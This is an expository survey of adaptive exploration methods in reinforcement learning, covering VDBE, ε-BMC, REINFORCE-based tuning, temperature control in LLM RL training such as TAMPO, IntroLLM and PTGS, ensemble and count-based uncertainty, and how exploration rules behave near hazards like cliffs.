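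The alternatives were less consistent. Exponential schedules worked well on the grid but poorly on the supply chain with tabular learning. Slow power-law schedules did well on the tabular supply chain but lost their advantage with a DQN. For VDBE, small values of σ suited the grid and CartPole, while larger ones suited the supply chain. Gimelfarb and colleagues suspect that VDBE reacts too strongly to noise, which their method smooths out.

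That is fairly good evidence that ε-BMC is a sensible way to produce a declining ε, but the method still has a constant to tune. In the tabular experiments, the starting value of u was 1 for the grid, 10 for CartPole and 1,000 for the supply chain, and the paper acknowledges that results were sensitive to it. A designer has to choose this value much as a VDBE user has to choose σ. None of the three tasks changed during training, so it did no harm that ε could never rise again. The paper leaves a version with a separate ε for each state to later work.

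### Learning the exploration parameter from reward

In 2012, Tokic and Palm introduced a more direct method, REINFORCE exploration control, which tries different exploration rates and keeps the ones that produce higher returns. It uses an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992 for learning actions on a continuous scale, and treats the exploration parameter as the action.

At the start of each episode, the agent draws a value x from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation w. It uses x as its exploration rate for the whole episode and adds up the reward ρ. It also keeps a running average ρ̄ of the rewards from earlier episodes. Afterwards it shifts the mean:

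μ ← μ + α_R (ρ − ρ̄)(x − μ)/w²

The mean moves towards x if the episode's return was above average and away from x if it was below. Tokic and Palm suggest setting the learning rate α_R to αw², which cancels the division by w² and leaves a change of α(ρ − ρ̄)(x − μ). Suppose μ is 0.30, α is 0.2, the average return is 10 and the agent draws an ε of 0.40. A return of 12 raises the mean by 0.2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.04, and a return of 7 lowers it by 0.06.

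A similar rule adjusts w. The distribution widens when values far from the mean give good results and narrows when values near the mean do. The agent therefore searches less once it has found a rate that works.

Unlike ε-BMC, this rule can raise or lower ε, and it uses the rewards the agent received. It also works for other parameters. Tokic and Palm used it to set the softmax temperature, the ε in Max-Boltzmann exploration and the σ in VDBE-Softmax. The last use partly answers the complaint that σ needs tuning by hand.

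However, the step size depends on the units of reward. In one of Tokic and Palm's tasks, reaching the better goal is worth 1,000 points and α is 0.7. If ε is drawn 0.1 above the mean and the episode's return beats the average by 1,000, the formula moves the mean by 70, although ε must lie between 0 and 1. Tokic and Palm limit all the parameters, and with rewards this large, those limits may largely determine the mean.

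The rule also ignores that much of the benefit of exploring comes in later episodes, after the agent has learned from what it found. An episode's reward measures how well the agent is doing now. With the same action values, an episode at ε = 0 will usually yield more reward than one at ε = 0.3, so the rule tends to favour low exploration unless exploring increases reward within the same episode.

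This bias is probably stronger in the local version, which keeps a separate mean, standard deviation and average for each state. It scores an exploration rate by the updated value of the action the agent then took. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest value, so low exploration rates nearly always score well. Tokic and Palm did find that the local version became greedy too quickly in a cliff-walking task that changed during training.

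The other test was a version of the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Reaching the top on the left ends the episode with no reward, and reaching the top on the right earns 1,000 points. Every other action subtracts 1 point. Purely greedy agents averaged 114 points per episode, so most of them probably learned to go left. Purely random agents averaged −5,440.

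Over 200 runs, the local version combined with Q-learning gave the best results for every exploration method, despite its greedy tendency. For Max-Boltzmann exploration, the global version did almost as well and needs only one set of parameters for each starting state. Some global agents got worse before they improved because they learned the route to the left before discovering the one to the right.

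In *Adapting the Exploration Rate for Value-of-Information-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sledge and Príncipe (2022) use information theory to ask how much reward an agent can obtain when its choice of action can depend only to a limited extent on its state. This leads to a weighted-random policy in which a single parameter sets the amount of exploration. Their algorithm changes this parameter gradually, following the best policy as it shifts, and bases the size of each change on what the agent has learned so far.

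The algorithm provably converges to the best policy under some assumptions, including enough time in the environment. On the Game Boy games *Centipede* and *Millipede*, it found better policies in fewer episodes than ε-greedy and softmax exploration did with either fixed or variable schedules. However, it requires a much more complicated optimisation than any of the rules above.

### Choosing the temperature of a language model

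The same trade-off arises when developers train a large language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a softmax with temperature τ turns the scores into probabilities, as it did with action values in the first section.

In a common set-up, the model writes a group of responses to the same maths problem and a program marks each one right or wrong. The GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) algorithm then gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the responses are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A low sampling temperature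 makes such groups more common, while a very high one makes the model write nonsense.

Most developers pick one temperature and keep it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, lower it within each response, reasoning that the first tokens determine the general approach and later ones fill in the details. With their settings for small models, the temperature falls from 1.2 to 0.1 over about 19 tokens at the start of training and about 390 by training step 100, because responses tend to get longer as training proceeds. The schedule is still set by hand, although it depends on token position as well as training step.

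*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAMPO, a method that uses rewards to choose the temperature. TAMPO keeps a probability for each of ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5 and draws one for each training step. Testing all ten separately would take a lot of compute, so TAMPO reuses responses the model has already written. The likelihood of a response at any other temperature is easy to calculate from the token scores. The paper proves that, apart from some unusual cases, this likelihood rises to a single peak and then falls as the temperature increases.

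For each response, TAMPO assigns a weight to each of the ten temperatures, with the highest weights on those that make the response most likely. The weights add up to 1. TAMPO then multiplies each weight by the response's advantage and adds the result to that temperature's score. If a correct response has an advantage of 1.5 and temperature 1.2 has a weight of 0.6, the score for that temperature rises by 0.9. A wrong response lowers the scores of the temperatures that make it more likely. A running average of these scores determines the probability of choosing each temperature at the next step.

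Dang and colleagues used TAMPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on five sets of maths problems. The model solved an average of 44.5% at the first attempt, up from 39.1% before training. The best of three fixed temperatures gave 42.6%, and a temperature that rose steadily from 0.9 to 1.5 gave 42.8%. With eight attempts per problem, TAMPO solved 63.8% and the best fixed temperature 62.1%. On a test of common-sense reasoning with a different model, TAMPO scored 76.1% and ordinary GRPO 75.1%.

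These gains are small, and a few problems account for much of them. AIME 2024, one of the five sets, has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the average. TAMPO solved two more of them than the model trained with a rising temperature did, which accounts for 1.3 of the 1.7 points between the two methods.

TAMPO also adds new constants to tune. When Dang and colleagues always chose the temperature with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, the average fell to 40.9%, below all three fixed temperatures. A slower running average gave 41.6%. The method has to explore temperatures to learn which is best, so it still faces the problem of how much to explore, now when choosing temperatures.

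### A temperature for every token

In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) add a small network that sets the temperature while the model is writing. Before each token, the network takes the model's internal state as input and selects whether to keep the current temperature or draw a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. GRPO trains this network with the same advantages as the model itself, so temperature choices that lead to correct answers become more likely. Tokic and Palm's method uses the same principle, but here the distribution depends on what the model has written so far.

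The system, called IntroLLM, was compared with the other approaches on two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The first two columns of results give the average share of correct responses on six maths benchmarks. The last two give the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, averaged over three of the benchmarks.

| Temperature in training | Correct, 1.7B | Correct, 4B | Solved in eight, 1.7B | Solved in eight, 4B |
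|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9% | 38.5% | 56.1% | 68.4% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4% | 39.6% | 59.6% | 68.2% |
| Falling within each response | 29.4% | 39.7% | 59.7% | 68.8% |
| TAMPO | 28.3% | 38.8% | 59.4% | 69.2% |
| IntroLLM | 30.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 73.5% |

IntroLLM ranks first in every column, but a fixed temperature of 1.2 comes within about 1.3 points of it on average accuracy. TAMPO does worse than that fixed temperature on both models, which casts some doubt on its earlier advantage. But Zhou and colleagues used different models and allowed about half as many tokens per response, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

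It's also unclear how much of IntroLLM's lead comes from better exploration. Each method used its own way of setting the temperature during the tests, so IntroLLM could lower the temperature for calculations and raise it elsewhere. Some of the gain may come from writing better answers with the same knowledge. Testing all the trained models at the same temperature would separate the two effects.

The network learned to raise the temperature on harder problems and around words such as "assume" and "consider", where the reasoning could branch, and to lower it during calculations. The average temperature rose, fell and then rose again during training. Neither a conventional declining schedule nor ε-BMC would have produced that last rise.

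Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing a new temperature at every token. On the 4B model, this scored 47.9% on three benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for choosing one temperature per problem and 50.8% for the full method. Being able to change the temperature apparently helps only if the network can also keep it unchanged.

### Exploring more on problems the model fails

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a Beta distribution, but bases it on real successes and failures. Its method, posterior-tempered group sampling (PTGS), estimates how often the model succeeds on each problem. Whenever a problem comes up, PTGS draws a success rate from that problem's current Beta distribution and compares it with a target. It uses a higher temperature if the drawn rate is below the target and a lower temperature if it is above.

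For example, with a target of 50% and a maximum temperature of 1.5, a drawn success rate of 10% gives a temperature of about 1.38, a rate of 50% gives 1, and a rate of 90% gives 0.72.

Each time a problem comes up, PTGS multiplies the earlier counts of successes and failures by 0.95 before adding the new ones, so old results gradually lose weight. If a model that had long solved a problem every time began to fail every time, the estimate would drop to about one half after 14 more visits. The temperature can therefore rise again when performance gets worse, unlike ε in ε-BMC.

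Oh and colleagues used PTGS to train a model with 7 billion parameters on two puzzles. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in FrozenLake it crosses a frozen lake without falling through a hole. They trained with GRPO and with PPO, another widely used algorithm, and averaged five runs for each combination:

| Task and algorithm | One attempt, fixed temperature | One attempt, PTGS | 128 attempts, fixed temperature | 128 attempts, PTGS |
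|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, PPO | 46.5% | 61.1% | 55.0% | 69.7% |
| Sokoban, GRPO | 36.5% | 39.1% | 55.3% | 72.5% |
| FrozenLake, PPO | 63.7% | 65.0% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| FrozenLake, GRPO | 63.4% | 67.3% | 77.8% | 81.2% |

Before training, the model solved 20.7% of the Sokoban puzzles and 26.3% of the FrozenLake puzzles on the first attempt. With 128 attempts, it solved 76.6% and 89.1%, more than any trained version. Training made the model more reliable on some puzzles but unable to solve others that it used to solve occasionally. PTGS recovered part of that loss and also raised the first-attempt score in all four cases.

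The likely reason is that it produces more groups with both successes and failures. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 15% of the time. Raising the chance to 5% increases that to 34%, so more than twice as many groups give GRPO something to learn from.

This only works if a higher temperature makes success more likely on hard problems, and it could easily make success less likely when a solution requires many precise consecutive steps. Oh and colleagues assume in their proof that a higher temperature helps. As evidence, they report that PPO training with PTGS left fewer problems with no successes than training at a fixed temperature did.

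## When do value-based signals misjudge what is left to learn?

VDBE treats a changing value estimate as a sign that the agent has more to learn, and a steady one as a sign that it has learned enough. Both inferences can be wrong. Random rewards keep an estimate moving after the agent has learned all it can, and an estimate may be steady only because the agent hasn't received any reward yet.

### When rewards are noisy

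Suppose every action in a state pays +1 or −1 with equal chance and then ends the episode, so the true values are all 0. Once the estimates are near 0, there is nothing left to learn, but each reward still differs from the estimate by about 1. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, every update moves an estimate by about 0.1. With σ = 0.33, VDBE's formula then gives f = 0.15, so ε(s) stays near 0.15 forever. The later formula from VDBE-Softmax would give 0.26.

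Choosing at random doesn't lower the average reward when all the actions are equally good. But if one of four actions always gives a reward of −5, the agent soon learns this and still picks that action on nearly 4% of its visits, losing about 0.19 points per visit on average.

A shrinking learning rate removes the problem. If the rate is 1/n on the nth try of an action, the 100th reward moves the estimate by only 0.01, and f is about 0.015. But the estimate also responds slowly to real change. If the action starts to give a reward of +1 every time after 100 tries, its estimate needs another 100 tries to reach 0.5, compared with seven at a constant rate of 0.1.

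VDBE would not explore more after that change with either learning rate. The first reward after the change differs from the estimate by about 1, as every earlier reward did, and the errors only shrink from there. Noise can therefore keep ε high when there is no need to explore, and can also mask a change that calls for more exploration.

How much this matters depends on whether the noise varies from state to state, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out for measures of total uncertainty. If every state is equally noisy, differences in total uncertainty between states still mostly reflect what the agent has yet to learn, but if some states are noisier than others, the differences also reflect the noise. The same reasoning applies to VDBE. An agent using it would keep exploring the noisiest states however well it had learned them.

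### When there is no reward yet

Suppose the agent has four actions, all its values start at 0, and it hasn't found any reward. Every TD error is 0, so f is 0 and each visit multiplies ε(s) by 0.75. After n visits ε(s) is 0.75ⁿ, which is 0.32 after four visits, 0.10 after eight and 0.01 after 16. By then the agent still hasn't learned whether there is a reward ten steps further on.

*ε-BMC* instead leaves ε unchanged when all the actions in the next state have the same value, because its greedy and uniform targets are then equal and neither model predicts better than the other. If ε starts just below 0.5, it stays there until the agent's values begin to differ.

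That's a more sensible response to having no signal, but it doesn't depend on how much the agent has tried. If four actions really are equally good, the targets also match, and ε stays just as high after a million visits.

In a simulation, VDBE's mistake may not show at first. When several actions tie for the highest value, most programs that handle ties carefully pick among them at random. A "greedy" agent with all values at 0 therefore still wanders randomly, even at ε = 0.01. (If the program always takes the first action in the list, the agent gets stuck at once.)

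The harm appears when the agent finds a small reward nearby. In River Swim, a standard test of this, a fish can drift downstream to a small reward or struggle upstream to a large one. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) sets these rewards at 0.005 and 1 and starts the fish near the small one. At a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 0.005 moves an estimate by 0.0005, which gives an f below 0.001 with σ = 0.33. This f is far too small to raise ε, but the change in the estimate is enough to break the tie, so the agent would nearly always swim downstream from then on.

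A neural network's initial action values usually aren't tied, because its random starting weights already favour some actions. Wahab and colleagues noticed that their networks tended to give higher values to larger inputs. In the usual version of River Swim, this favours swimming upstream, which made some methods look better at exploring than they were. Wahab and colleagues reversed the coordinate to remove the advantage.

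### The units of reward

VDBE's ε also depends heavily on the scale of the rewards, even when the agent's knowledge is the same. In the noise example, ε settles near 0.91 if the payouts are +10 and −10 instead of +1 and −1, and near 0.015 if they are +0.1 and −0.1.

A designer can rescale σ to match the size of the rewards, but that doesn't work when one task contains both large and small rewards. In River Swim, a σ of 0.0005 would give an f of 0.46 for the first small reward. But then a change of just 0.005 in any value would give an f of almost 1, so ε would stay high near the large reward until the estimates there had settled to within a tiny fraction of that reward.

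ε-BMC mostly avoids this. It judges prediction errors against the spread of past returns, and multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both the errors and the spread by ten. Only the starting assumptions about the spread still depend on the units.

Another common fix is to clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1, as Wahab and colleagues did for Atari video games. This limits how far any single reward can move an estimate, but it also makes a reward of 100 indistinguishable from a reward of 1.

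### Disagreement between networks

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the task itself. VDBE's signal responds to both. A widely used alternative, described in *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025), is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and use the variance of their predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty.

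An example shows why this helps. Two tables estimate the value of the same coin-flip action, one starting at +1 and the other at −1. Each reward moves both estimates a tenth of the way towards the same number, so the gap between them shrinks by 10% whatever the reward is. After 50 updates, the gap is about 0.01.

The gap between the tables also helps when no reward has ever arrived, because an action's gap shrinks only when the agent tries that action. An untried action therefore keeps its full gap of 2. But the tables must learn from the same rewards. If each learned from separate coin flips, a constant learning rate would typically keep them about 0.3 apart forever.

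Ensembles can also measure the noise. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses networks that each predict a distribution of returns instead of an average. Epistemic uncertainty is how much the networks' distributions differ from one another, and aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of their average distribution. For the coin flip, well-trained networks would all assign probability one half to −1 and one half to +1, so epistemic uncertainty would be 0 and aleatoric uncertainty would be 1.

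*CIG* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. It trained agents on three grid-world tasks with and without a "noisy TV", a source of unpredictable observations that can hold the attention of a novelty-seeking agent. With the noisy TV, the success rates of methods without an ensemble fell to near zero, while the two ensemble methods kept completing the tasks. These ensembles predicted the agent's next observation rather than action values, so the result supports the principle more than any particular rule for setting ε.

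Disagreement can miss patterns that the agent can't observe, though. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) points out that something a model can't identify from its inputs behaves like noise to it, even if it is predictable in principle. Suppose a hidden switch, not a coin, decides between +1 and −1. Networks that can't see the switch will all learn an average of 0 and agree, although an agent with a better sensor would have more to learn.

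The other drawback is the extra computation, since five separate value networks need about five times as many training updates as one. In *CIG*, running the ensemble takes far more computation than turning its predictions into an exploration reward. To reduce this computation, *Contextual Similarity Distillation* tries to get similar uncertainty estimates from a single model.

### A bonus for actions the agent has never tried

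Wahab and colleagues' method, VBE, uses an ensemble with less compute and drops ε. The agent adds a bonus to each action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus is larger for actions that some unrelated networks have learned less about.

For each member of the ensemble, VBE creates two networks with random weights. The first, F, never changes. The second, F̂, tries to learn F by temporal-difference updates on an invented reward:

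r_F = F(s,a) − γF(s′,a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent rates best in the next state. If the agent adds up these rewards along its path, with discounting, all the terms cancel except F(s,a). The correct value is therefore F itself, which the program already knows, so it can measure the error exactly. The bonus is the largest error in the ensemble:

b(s,a) = maxᵢ |F̂ᵢ(s,a) − Fᵢ(s,a)|

The agent then picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + c·b(s,a), where the designer sets c.

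For example, if F(s,a) is 0.8, F(s′,a′) is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the invented reward is 0.35. Once F̂ has learned the correct value of 0.5 for the next step, its target is 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8, which matches F(s,a). If chance had led to a different next state, the two next-step terms would still have cancelled, so random transitions don't sustain the bonus.

The bonus doesn't use the task's own rewards, so it can't stay high because they are noisy or vanish because they are missing. The right value of c still depends on the units of reward, because c sets the size of the bonus relative to the action values.

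Wahab and colleagues tested the silent case directly with DeepSea, a square grid in which each move takes the agent down one row and either left or right. They removed all rewards and counted how many states each agent visited in 10,000 episodes, averaging five runs. They compared VBE with these methods:

- Bootstrap DQN picks one member of an ensemble of value networks at random and follows it for an episode.
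- DQN-P, a DQN with a fixed random function added to its values, is similar but has only one network.
- Random network distillation (RND) gives a bonus reward for states where a network fails to predict the output of a fixed random one.
- ACB also gives a bonus reward, based on an ensemble.

VBE visited every state at every grid size. Bootstrap DQN did so on grids of size 30 and 35 but not on larger ones, and the other methods never did. On the grid of size 50, which has 1,275 states, ACB and DQN-P largely stopped finding new states early on, and RND found them slowly.

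RND and ACB do badly here because they add a bonus only after the agent has seen a state, which encourages it to return but not to go there in the first place. VBE's bonus for an untried action is high from the start.

With rewards restored, VBE also learned fastest and finished best on River Swim, DeepSea and two other small tasks. On six Atari games, VBE beat Bootstrap DQN every time, but RND was slightly better on *Pitfall*, ACB overtook VBE on *Gravitar*, and no method did well on *Private Eye*. The Atari comparisons used only three runs each. None of the experiments included VDBE or ordinary ε-greedy, so they don't show how much a designer would gain by replacing either with VBE.

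VBE updates only one randomly chosen member of the ensemble at each step. Wahab and colleagues therefore put its computation at twice that of Double DQN, the algorithm they built it on, regardless of the ensemble's size, but this figure covers only training updates. The agent must still evaluate every member to choose an action, so with 20 members it runs 40 extra networks, although running a network takes much less computation than training it.

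### Combining value errors with state counts

Counting visits is a more direct way to detect what the agent hasn't tried. Captari, Sasso and Sabatelli (2024), in *VDSC*, combine counts with a value signal from *When should agents explore?* (2021), called value promise discrepancy. It compares what the agent expected k steps ago with what has happened since:

V(s_{t−k}) − (discounted rewards over the k steps) − γᵏV(s_t)

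V(s) is the estimated return from state s. If the agent expected 10 points, has since collected 2 and now expects 5 more, the discrepancy between its earlier estimate and the updated total is 3, ignoring discounting. Captari and colleagues use the estimate from five steps earlier.

On its own, this signal shares VDBE's weaknesses, and noise affects it even more. Over five coin-flip rewards of +1 or −1, the total is on average nearly 2 points away from its expected value of 0. Because the signal uses the rewards themselves, a smaller learning rate doesn't reduce this noise. Captari and colleagues acknowledge that the discrepancy may be high simply because a state is volatile or training has just begun, and that it contains no information about novelty.

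The value-based signal is therefore supplemented with a second one, 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to similar states. This second signal falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 after 100 visits. An Atari agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so a hashing method called SimHash compresses each screen to a 256-bit code, and screens with the same code are counted together.

The method turns the two signals into a decision as follows:

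1. It standardises each signal, by subtracting its recent average and dividing by its recent standard deviation.
2. It takes the exponential of the result and divides it by the recent average of these exponentials.
3. It multiplies this by a target exploration rate, which gives a probability for each signal, capped at 1.
4. It averages the two probabilities and explores with that probability.

Suppose the target rate is 1%, the value discrepancy is two standard deviations above its usual level, and the count signal is at its usual level. If both signals are roughly normally distributed, the probability is about 4.5% from the value discrepancy and 0.6% from the count signal, so the agent explores with a probability of about 2.5%.

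Standardising makes the method insensitive to the units of reward. It also prevents noise from keeping the overall exploration rate high, though noise can still draw exploration towards noisy states. But both advantages depend on the target rate, which Captari and colleagues lower from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames. The amount of exploration therefore still follows a preset schedule, and the signals only determine when the agent explores.

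The experiments compared VDSC with ε-greedy, softmax and Noisy Nets, which adds learned random noise to a network's weights. All agents used Rainbow, an extended form of DQN. The main tests covered four Atari games, with three runs of 100 million frames for each. VDSC did best on *Frostbite* and *Gravitar*, two games that are hard to explore, and it also beat versions that used only one of its two signals.

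On *Frostbite*, VDSC explored on about 1% of steps, the same as ε-greedy, so its advantage there probably came from better timing. However, the comparison used only three runs and didn't include VDBE. VDSC adds little computation because it needs a hash and a table of counts but no additional network.

### Exploring only where the agent is uncertain

Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, argue that timing also matters because in many tasks an agent has to repeat a long sequence of correct actions before it reaches anything new. With four actions and ε = 0.01, an ε-greedy agent has about one chance in 1,900 of completing 1,000 steps without a random departure from its preferred actions.

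The ADEU framework lets the designer choose any measure of uncertainty, f(s). At each step, the agent draws an action from a distribution centred on its current policy. The distribution widens as f(s) increases, so the agent mostly follows what it has learned unless uncertainty is high. In some randomly chosen episodes, the agent ignores f(s) and explores at a constant level, in case its current policy isn't the best one.

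Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis describe VDBE as a special case of ADEU in which f(s) is the TD error. They don't test this version, which would have both failures described above. They prove that ADEU explores efficiently in tasks where each state has one correct action that leads to a better state. But the proof assumes that f(s) falls once the agent has found that action, and a given measure may not do so.

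Their first experiment used a grid of 1,500 by 1,500 tiles with holes that end the episode. ADEU measured uncertainty by counting visits to each tile. They ran each agent five times for 30,000 episodes and switched exploration off for evaluation:

| Method | Average reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 334 | 983 |
| Reward bonus for rarely visited tiles | 393 | 989 |
| Five Q-learning agents, with a bonus for disagreement (UCB) | 36,070 | 104,487 |
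| ADEU with visit counts | 88,854 | 104,487 |

Only ADEU and UCB learned the route to the goal. ADEU needed 4,515 episodes, compared with 16,800 for UCB. ADEU also used less memory. The grid has 2.25 million tiles and four actions, so UCB stores about 45 million values, while ADEU stores 9 million plus the counts.

The total reward of 104,487 in this table shouldn't be possible, because Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis give the goal a reward of 10,000 in their appendix and the step rewards in their formula add up to less than 10 per episode. At least one of these figures is probably a misprint, but the gap between agents that reached the goal and those that didn't is still clear.

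The second experiment used six simulated robots, with 15 runs for each method. The underlying algorithm was TD3, which outputs a continuous action, such as the force on each joint, and explores by adding random noise. One version of ADEU used RND's prediction error as f(s), and another used disagreement between value estimates. The table gives average rewards:

| Robot task | Constant noise | ADEU, RND error | ADEU, disagreement | UCB | RND reward bonus | Noisy Nets |
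|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 564 | 745 | 413 | 355 | 1 | 519 |
| Hopper | 376 | 733 | 293 | 245 | 10 | 429 |
| Swimmer | 40 | 52 | 36 | 32 | −3 | 30 |
| Ant | 345 | 1,072 | 1,134 | 585 | −2,658 | 364 |
| Humanoid | 86 | 313 | 512 | 89 | 85 | 75 |
| Humanoid Standup | 61,511 | 73,895 | 72,978 | 54,928 | 55,211 | 62,152 |

ADEU with the RND error beat all the methods outside the framework on every task. The version based on ensemble disagreement did well on the three hardest tasks but lost to constant noise on the other three. So an ensemble isn't automatically a better guide to exploration, even though it can in principle separate ignorance from noise.

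ADEU's advantage on these tasks may come from using less noise rather than from exploring at the right moments. Its formula keeps the noise level between 0.1 and 0.2, while the constant-noise agent always uses 0.2. Outside the episodes of constant exploration, ADEU never uses more noise than that agent and usually uses less. An agent with constant noise of 0.1 or 0.15 would have tested this explanation, but the comparison didn't include one.

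Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis also considered a formula that would let the noise fall to zero. They rejected it because an agent that repeats the same actions collects nearly identical experience, and its network may then forget what it learned elsewhere.

Reward scale remains a problem for the version based on disagreement. If the value estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise level is about 0.12. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises it to almost 0.2, close to its maximum. The RND version doesn't depend on reward, but it needed its own scaling constant, which the researchers set to 187.5 after trying many values. They didn't apply this constant to the competing agent that used RND as a reward bonus, which may help explain its very poor results.

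The amount of computation ADEU needs depends on the uncertainty measure. Visit counts add almost none, RND adds one network to train and one fixed network to run, and disagreement needs several value estimates. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis don't report running times.

Another test of ADEU used DeepSea with its usual rewards, where the agent must go right at every step to reach the treasure. ADEU solved grids of about 80 by 80, while the best alternatives struggled beyond 60. But this version started exploring with a fixed probability, without measuring what the agent knew. It then repeated "left" or "right" for a random number of steps, which suits DeepSea because repeating "right" is the solution.

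## What happens when a reward-tuned explorer meets a hazard?

A disaster that lowers the agent's reward produces a very large TD error. VDBE raises the exploration rate after large errors, whether the outcome was better or worse than expected.

### One step off a cliff

Suppose an agent stands beside a cliff with four possible actions, one of which is to step off. It knows this state fairly well, so ε(s) has fallen to 0.05. It rates stepping off at 0 and the other actions slightly higher. Then a random choice takes it over the edge, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode. With a learning rate of 0.2, σ = 1 and δ = 0.25, VDBE does the following:

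1. The TD error is −100, so the value of stepping off drops from 0 to −20.
2. A change of 20 is far larger than σ, so f is almost exactly 1.
3. The exploration rate becomes 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.29.

After the fall, VDBE makes exploration nearly six times as likely, which raises the agent's chance of stepping off at random from about 1.3% to 7.2% per visit. All the remaining danger comes from exploration, because the agent won't step off when it acts greedily, as −20 is easily the lowest value in that state.

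If nothing else surprising happens, ε(s) then shrinks by a quarter per visit and drops below 0.05 again after seven visits. Over that time the shock causes, on average, about one extra random action and a quarter of an extra fall. A smaller δ doesn't change this total, because ε(s) rises less but stays raised for longer.

A second fall has nearly the same effect as the first, since it still moves the value by 16. Even the tenth moves it by 2.7, which gives an f of 0.87. If the designer raises the penalty to 1,000 points to make the agent more careful, the agent has to fall about ten more times before the changes become that small.

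If the rule instead kept the sign of the change, a value change of −20 would give an f of about −1 and push ε(s) down to its minimum. This would prevent the agent from repeating the fall at random, but it would also stop the agent from looking for a better route.

The exploration policy in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* could be even more dangerous here, because its reward is the size of the main agent's TD error. The first fall would earn it 100 points. If the main agent corrected a fifth of its error each time, the next two falls would earn 80 and 64, so training could keep steering the exploration policy back to the cliff.

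### Choosing the exploratory action by value

VDBE-Softmax raises ε(s) just as much, but it favours exploratory actions with higher values. After rescaling, stepping off has a value of −1 and the other three actions have values close to +1. At τ = 1, the probability that an exploratory action is the fatal one is

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 3e) ≈ 4.3%

| | Exploration rate | Share of exploratory actions that are fatal | Chance of a random fall per visit |
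|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 0.05 | 25% | 1.3% |
| After it, VDBE | 0.29 | 25% | 7.2% |
| After it, VDBE-Softmax | 0.29 | 4.3% | 1.2% |

The agent now explores almost six times as often without increasing its risk, because nearly all the extra exploration goes to the three safe actions. A shock raises exploration where it is most dangerous, unless the choice of exploratory action also depends on value.

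However, 4.3% is also the lowest share of exploratory actions that VDBE-Softmax can give the fatal action when there are four actions. Rescaling sets the worst value to −1 whether the penalty is 100 points or a million, so the agent steps off in at least one of every 23 exploratory actions. Softmax on the original values would make this far rarer, but the exploration would then depend on the units of reward. Neither version helps before the first fall in a given state, because the agent has no reason yet to rate that action badly.

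### A cliff that grows

Researchers often test these methods on cliff walking, a grid world in which the agent must get from a start to a goal without stepping off a cliff. Tokic and Palm made the cliff longer twice during training:

| Episodes | Cliff tiles | Shortest route to the goal | Reward at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 1 | 4 steps | 3 |
| 201–1,000 | 10 | 22 steps | 21 |
| 1,001–3,000 | 20 | 42 steps | 41, or 500 at a second goal |

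All other steps subtract 1 point, so the shortest route to the original goal always totals 0. A fall subtracts 100 points and returns the agent to the start. An episode lasts at most 200 actions. Tokic and Palm averaged results over 500 runs and used REINFORCE exploration control to tune each method's exploration parameter.

Purely greedy agents ended up averaging 0 points per episode, while purely random agents averaged −2,750, which implies about 26 falls per episode. By episode 3,000, all the tuned methods scored above 0. Among the versions that kept one parameter setting for a whole episode, VDBE-Softmax earned the most and Max-Boltzmann came second.

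The greedy result suggests that the agents didn't need extra exploration to get around the longer cliff. Once a fall lowers the value of the old route, a greedy agent tries something else. Starting the action values at 0 also encouraged the agents to try new actions. Exploration helped in the last phase because it led agents to the second goal.

The scores don't show how often the agents fell. An agent that fell four times, took 60 ordinary steps and then reached the second goal would score about 500 − 400 − 60 = 40. That is higher than the greedy agent's 0, although the greedy agent may not have fallen at all.

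### Safety with good and bad settings

Tokic, Ertle and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Exploration/Exploitation Trade-Offs in Safety-Critical Applications*, used a changing cliff to represent a danger that a service robot's designers had not foreseen. They compared exploration methods at their best and worst parameter settings and measured falls per action. They concluded that VDBE-Softmax suited such situations better than ε-greedy or softmax because its results depended less on the setting.

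Philipp Ertle extended this work in a doctoral thesis, *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (2013). The number of falls per action depends on how dangerous the grid is, so Ertle compared each agent with one that moved at random. An episode scores 0 if the agent doesn't fall. Otherwise, it scores 1 divided by the probability that the random agent would have fallen within the same number of actions, so a 50% probability gives a score of 2. An average near 1 means the agent is no safer than random movement.

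In this version, a fall lost the agent 500 points and ended the episode. The three phases lasted 500, 1,500 and 3,000 episodes. In the last phase, a random agent was almost certain to fall within 200 actions and had about seven chances in a trillion of reaching the goal.

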